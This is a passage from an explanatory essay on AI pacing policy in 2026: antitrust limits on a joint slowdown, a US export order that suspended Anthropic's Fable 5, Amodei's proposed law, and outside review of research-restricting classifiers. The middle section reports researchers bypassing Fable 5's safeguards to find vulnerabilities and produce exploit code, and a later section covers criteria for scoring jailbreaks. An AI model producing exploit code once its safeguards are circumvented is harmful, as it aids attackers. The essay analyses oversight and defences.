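If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to refuse the same customers, the restriction would be more effective but much riskier legally. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious when powerful competitors jointly refuse to deal with someone. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court would not consider whether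 competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition when it passed the Act.

Companies have also faced antitrust action for agreeing to hold back a technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay pollution controls, and the case was later settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Those agreements denied the public cleaner cars, whereas AI developers would say that a slowdown protects the public. EU law can exempt an agreement whose benefits outweigh its harm to competition, but the companies would have to prove those benefits, and a lower risk of catastrophe is hard to measure.

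The question has already reached an American court. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's that coordinating the pace would need an antitrust waiver and Sam Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The suit claims that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs will probably need more evidence than public statements, because companies can support the same policy without agreeing to carry it out.

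AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called the bid "moat-digging", according to a Law360 headline (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse". An exemption may be unnecessary if existing law can already distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from a cartel, a question the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put to its contributors in November.

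American companies are allowed to lobby together for a law, which is safer than agreeing among themselves to restrict the work. If Congress then required every developer to restrict the same work, each could obey without such an agreement. But the government would then be making the decision.

### Early access and export controls in June 2026

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for access to the most capable models. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order expressly did not authorise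 mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary scheme could miss important models if major developers declined to join.

Ten days later, on June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

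The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flagged more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

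The legal basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. That law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department often does this for chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but it had never issued such a broad order. It published neither the order nor its reasons, so most of what outsiders know comes from Anthropic.

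On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, and it waited until July for approval to release the model widely. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". Outsiders do not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

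Conner argued the point more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step created a licensing regime, but other companies could see from the export order what might happen if they refused a request. The Center leans left, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had already reached much the same conclusion in June, in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Just Security noted when the executive order came out that a formal licensing scheme would need authority from an existing or new statute.

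A government, unlike a company, can bind every developer in its territory, and it has access to intelligence that companies lack. But it also has interests of its own, and the Trump administration had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. The Center for American Progress worries that under secret rules a president could give one party early access to a new model before an election, or delay one company while approving a competitor in which the president's family had invested. These examples are hypothetical, but outsiders could not easily rule them out.

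The order on Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, which is shorter than most lawsuits. But Anthropic got it lifted by negotiating and changing its product, without appealing to anyone independent. Both this order and the earlier one concerned hacking rather than AI research, so they left open whether a developer may use a powerful model to build the next one.

### Amodei's plan to limit developers themselves

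Anthropic wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but under a law with fair and open procedures. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government block deployment, with fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue. The proposal would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and only companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

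On November 30, 2026, Amodei went further and outlined a law that would also apply to models a company uses only internally. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarises its five parts:

- Developers would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government, or testers it licensed, would test models and could block both releases and training.
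- Outside evaluators would work inside the labs with access like that of employees, much as bank supervisors do.
- A developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- The government could stop a developer from training or deploying a model whose abilities had outgrown its safeguards.

Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. During the 14 days, staff can still use the new model for safety and security work.

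Unlike a restriction on customers, this plan limits a developer's own use of AI help, so it addresses much of the complaint about self-dealing. It also resembles Jeremy Howard's suggestion to restrict the leading lab, though for a few months at most.

The 1.8-fold speed-up in METR's pilot experiment gives a rough idea of how much a wait would slow a lab. A lab that had to use its older model for 14 days would get as much done as it could have in about eight days with the newer one, so it would lose about six days. It would lose about 27 days in a 60-day wait and about 40 in a 90-day wait. The real loss would probably be smaller, since the experiment used a task that suits AI.

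Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced these steps, so investors do not seem to have expected much harm. Still, Amodei notes that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay matters.

Because safety work is exempt, somebody has to tell it apart from capabilities research. This would be easier for an evaluator with an employee's access to the lab than for a classifier that judges customers' requests, because the evaluator could read the project plan, talk to the researchers and see what they did with the results.

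The plan met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the rules, or the officials who enforce them, to serve its interests. The objection is strongest against the requirements for testing and resident evaluators, which a company as large as Anthropic can afford more easily than a newcomer. Amodei also wants tighter export controls on China, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

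The waiting period is harder to explain as regulatory capture. It would apply when a company trained a significantly more capable model, so it would probably restrict the leader most often. A company that was only catching up might never have to wait. Much would depend on how Congress defined "significantly more capable", and Anthropic would no doubt lobby over the definition.

OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's. It called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but gave the government no role and included no means of enforcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. The administration had already chosen a similar approach in September, when Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms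 as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

### What an outside panel could do

A developer could run a classifier day to day while an outside panel reviews how the developer used it. Nobody seems to have published a complete design for reviewing restrictions on AI research, but people have proposed most of the parts for other purposes.

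A panel would need published criteria for judging decisions. After the June order, Anthropic began drafting shared criteria with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Jailbreaks would be scored on how much ability they give an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task they work for, how easily someone could turn them into attacks, and how easily others could find them. The same approach could work for AI research, though this is an inference, not part of the proposal. The criteria might include how much faster a project would go with the AI's help than with the best substitute, how large the training run is, and whether the results would help safety researchers.

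The *Thoughts* essay quotes an answer from Claude Fable 5 about the restriction on AI research, which included a call for "independent auditing of what the interventions actually target" and firm limits on their scope. The model had read articles about the controversy first, so its answer may largely repeat what critics were already writing. Amodei's resident evaluators could do such an audit, as could METR, which has already worked inside the company.

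How such an audit might work is again an inference. Auditors could read a random sample of 400 flagged requests to estimate the share of correct flags to within about five percentage points. Requests that the classifier missed would be harder to find. In the earlier example, it missed only 30 out of a million requests, so a random sample of 10,000 unflagged requests would probably contain none of them. Auditors would do better to send in test requests, some of them disguised pretraining work and others genuine safety research. They would also have to promise not to work for competitors, since they would be reading customers' research plans.

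People whose work the developer blocks also need a way to appeal. The Center for American Progress wants judicial review of any government order that restricts a model, and *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any system for licensing model weights should include First Amendment protections. Neither proposal covers decisions made by a private company's classifier. The NSA's review of cryptography papers had an appeals committee but no fixed deadline, and a researcher with a stalled training run can't wait long.

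One possible arrangement, which nobody has formally proposed, would give the developer two working days to review a blocked project and the panel two weeks to hear an appeal. If either missed its deadline, the researcher would get access until that decision was made. Appeals would have to be about whole projects, since no panel could hear one for every mistaken flag.

The panel's decisions would also have to bind the developer, by contract or by law. Otherwise Anthropic could ignore an inconvenient ruling, much as the cryptographers were free to ignore the NSA. If several developers set up the panel together, competition authorities might treat its rulings as an agreement among them.

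Restrictions could also expire unless the developer justified them again. The Center for American Progress proposes something similar for government restrictions on models, which would be temporary and which Congress could override. Extending this idea to a developer's classifier is an inference from how quickly substitutes catch up. If the restriction on Fable 5 had been set to expire after six months, Anthropic would have had to justify renewing it in December, when an open-weight model had already matched Fable 5's score.
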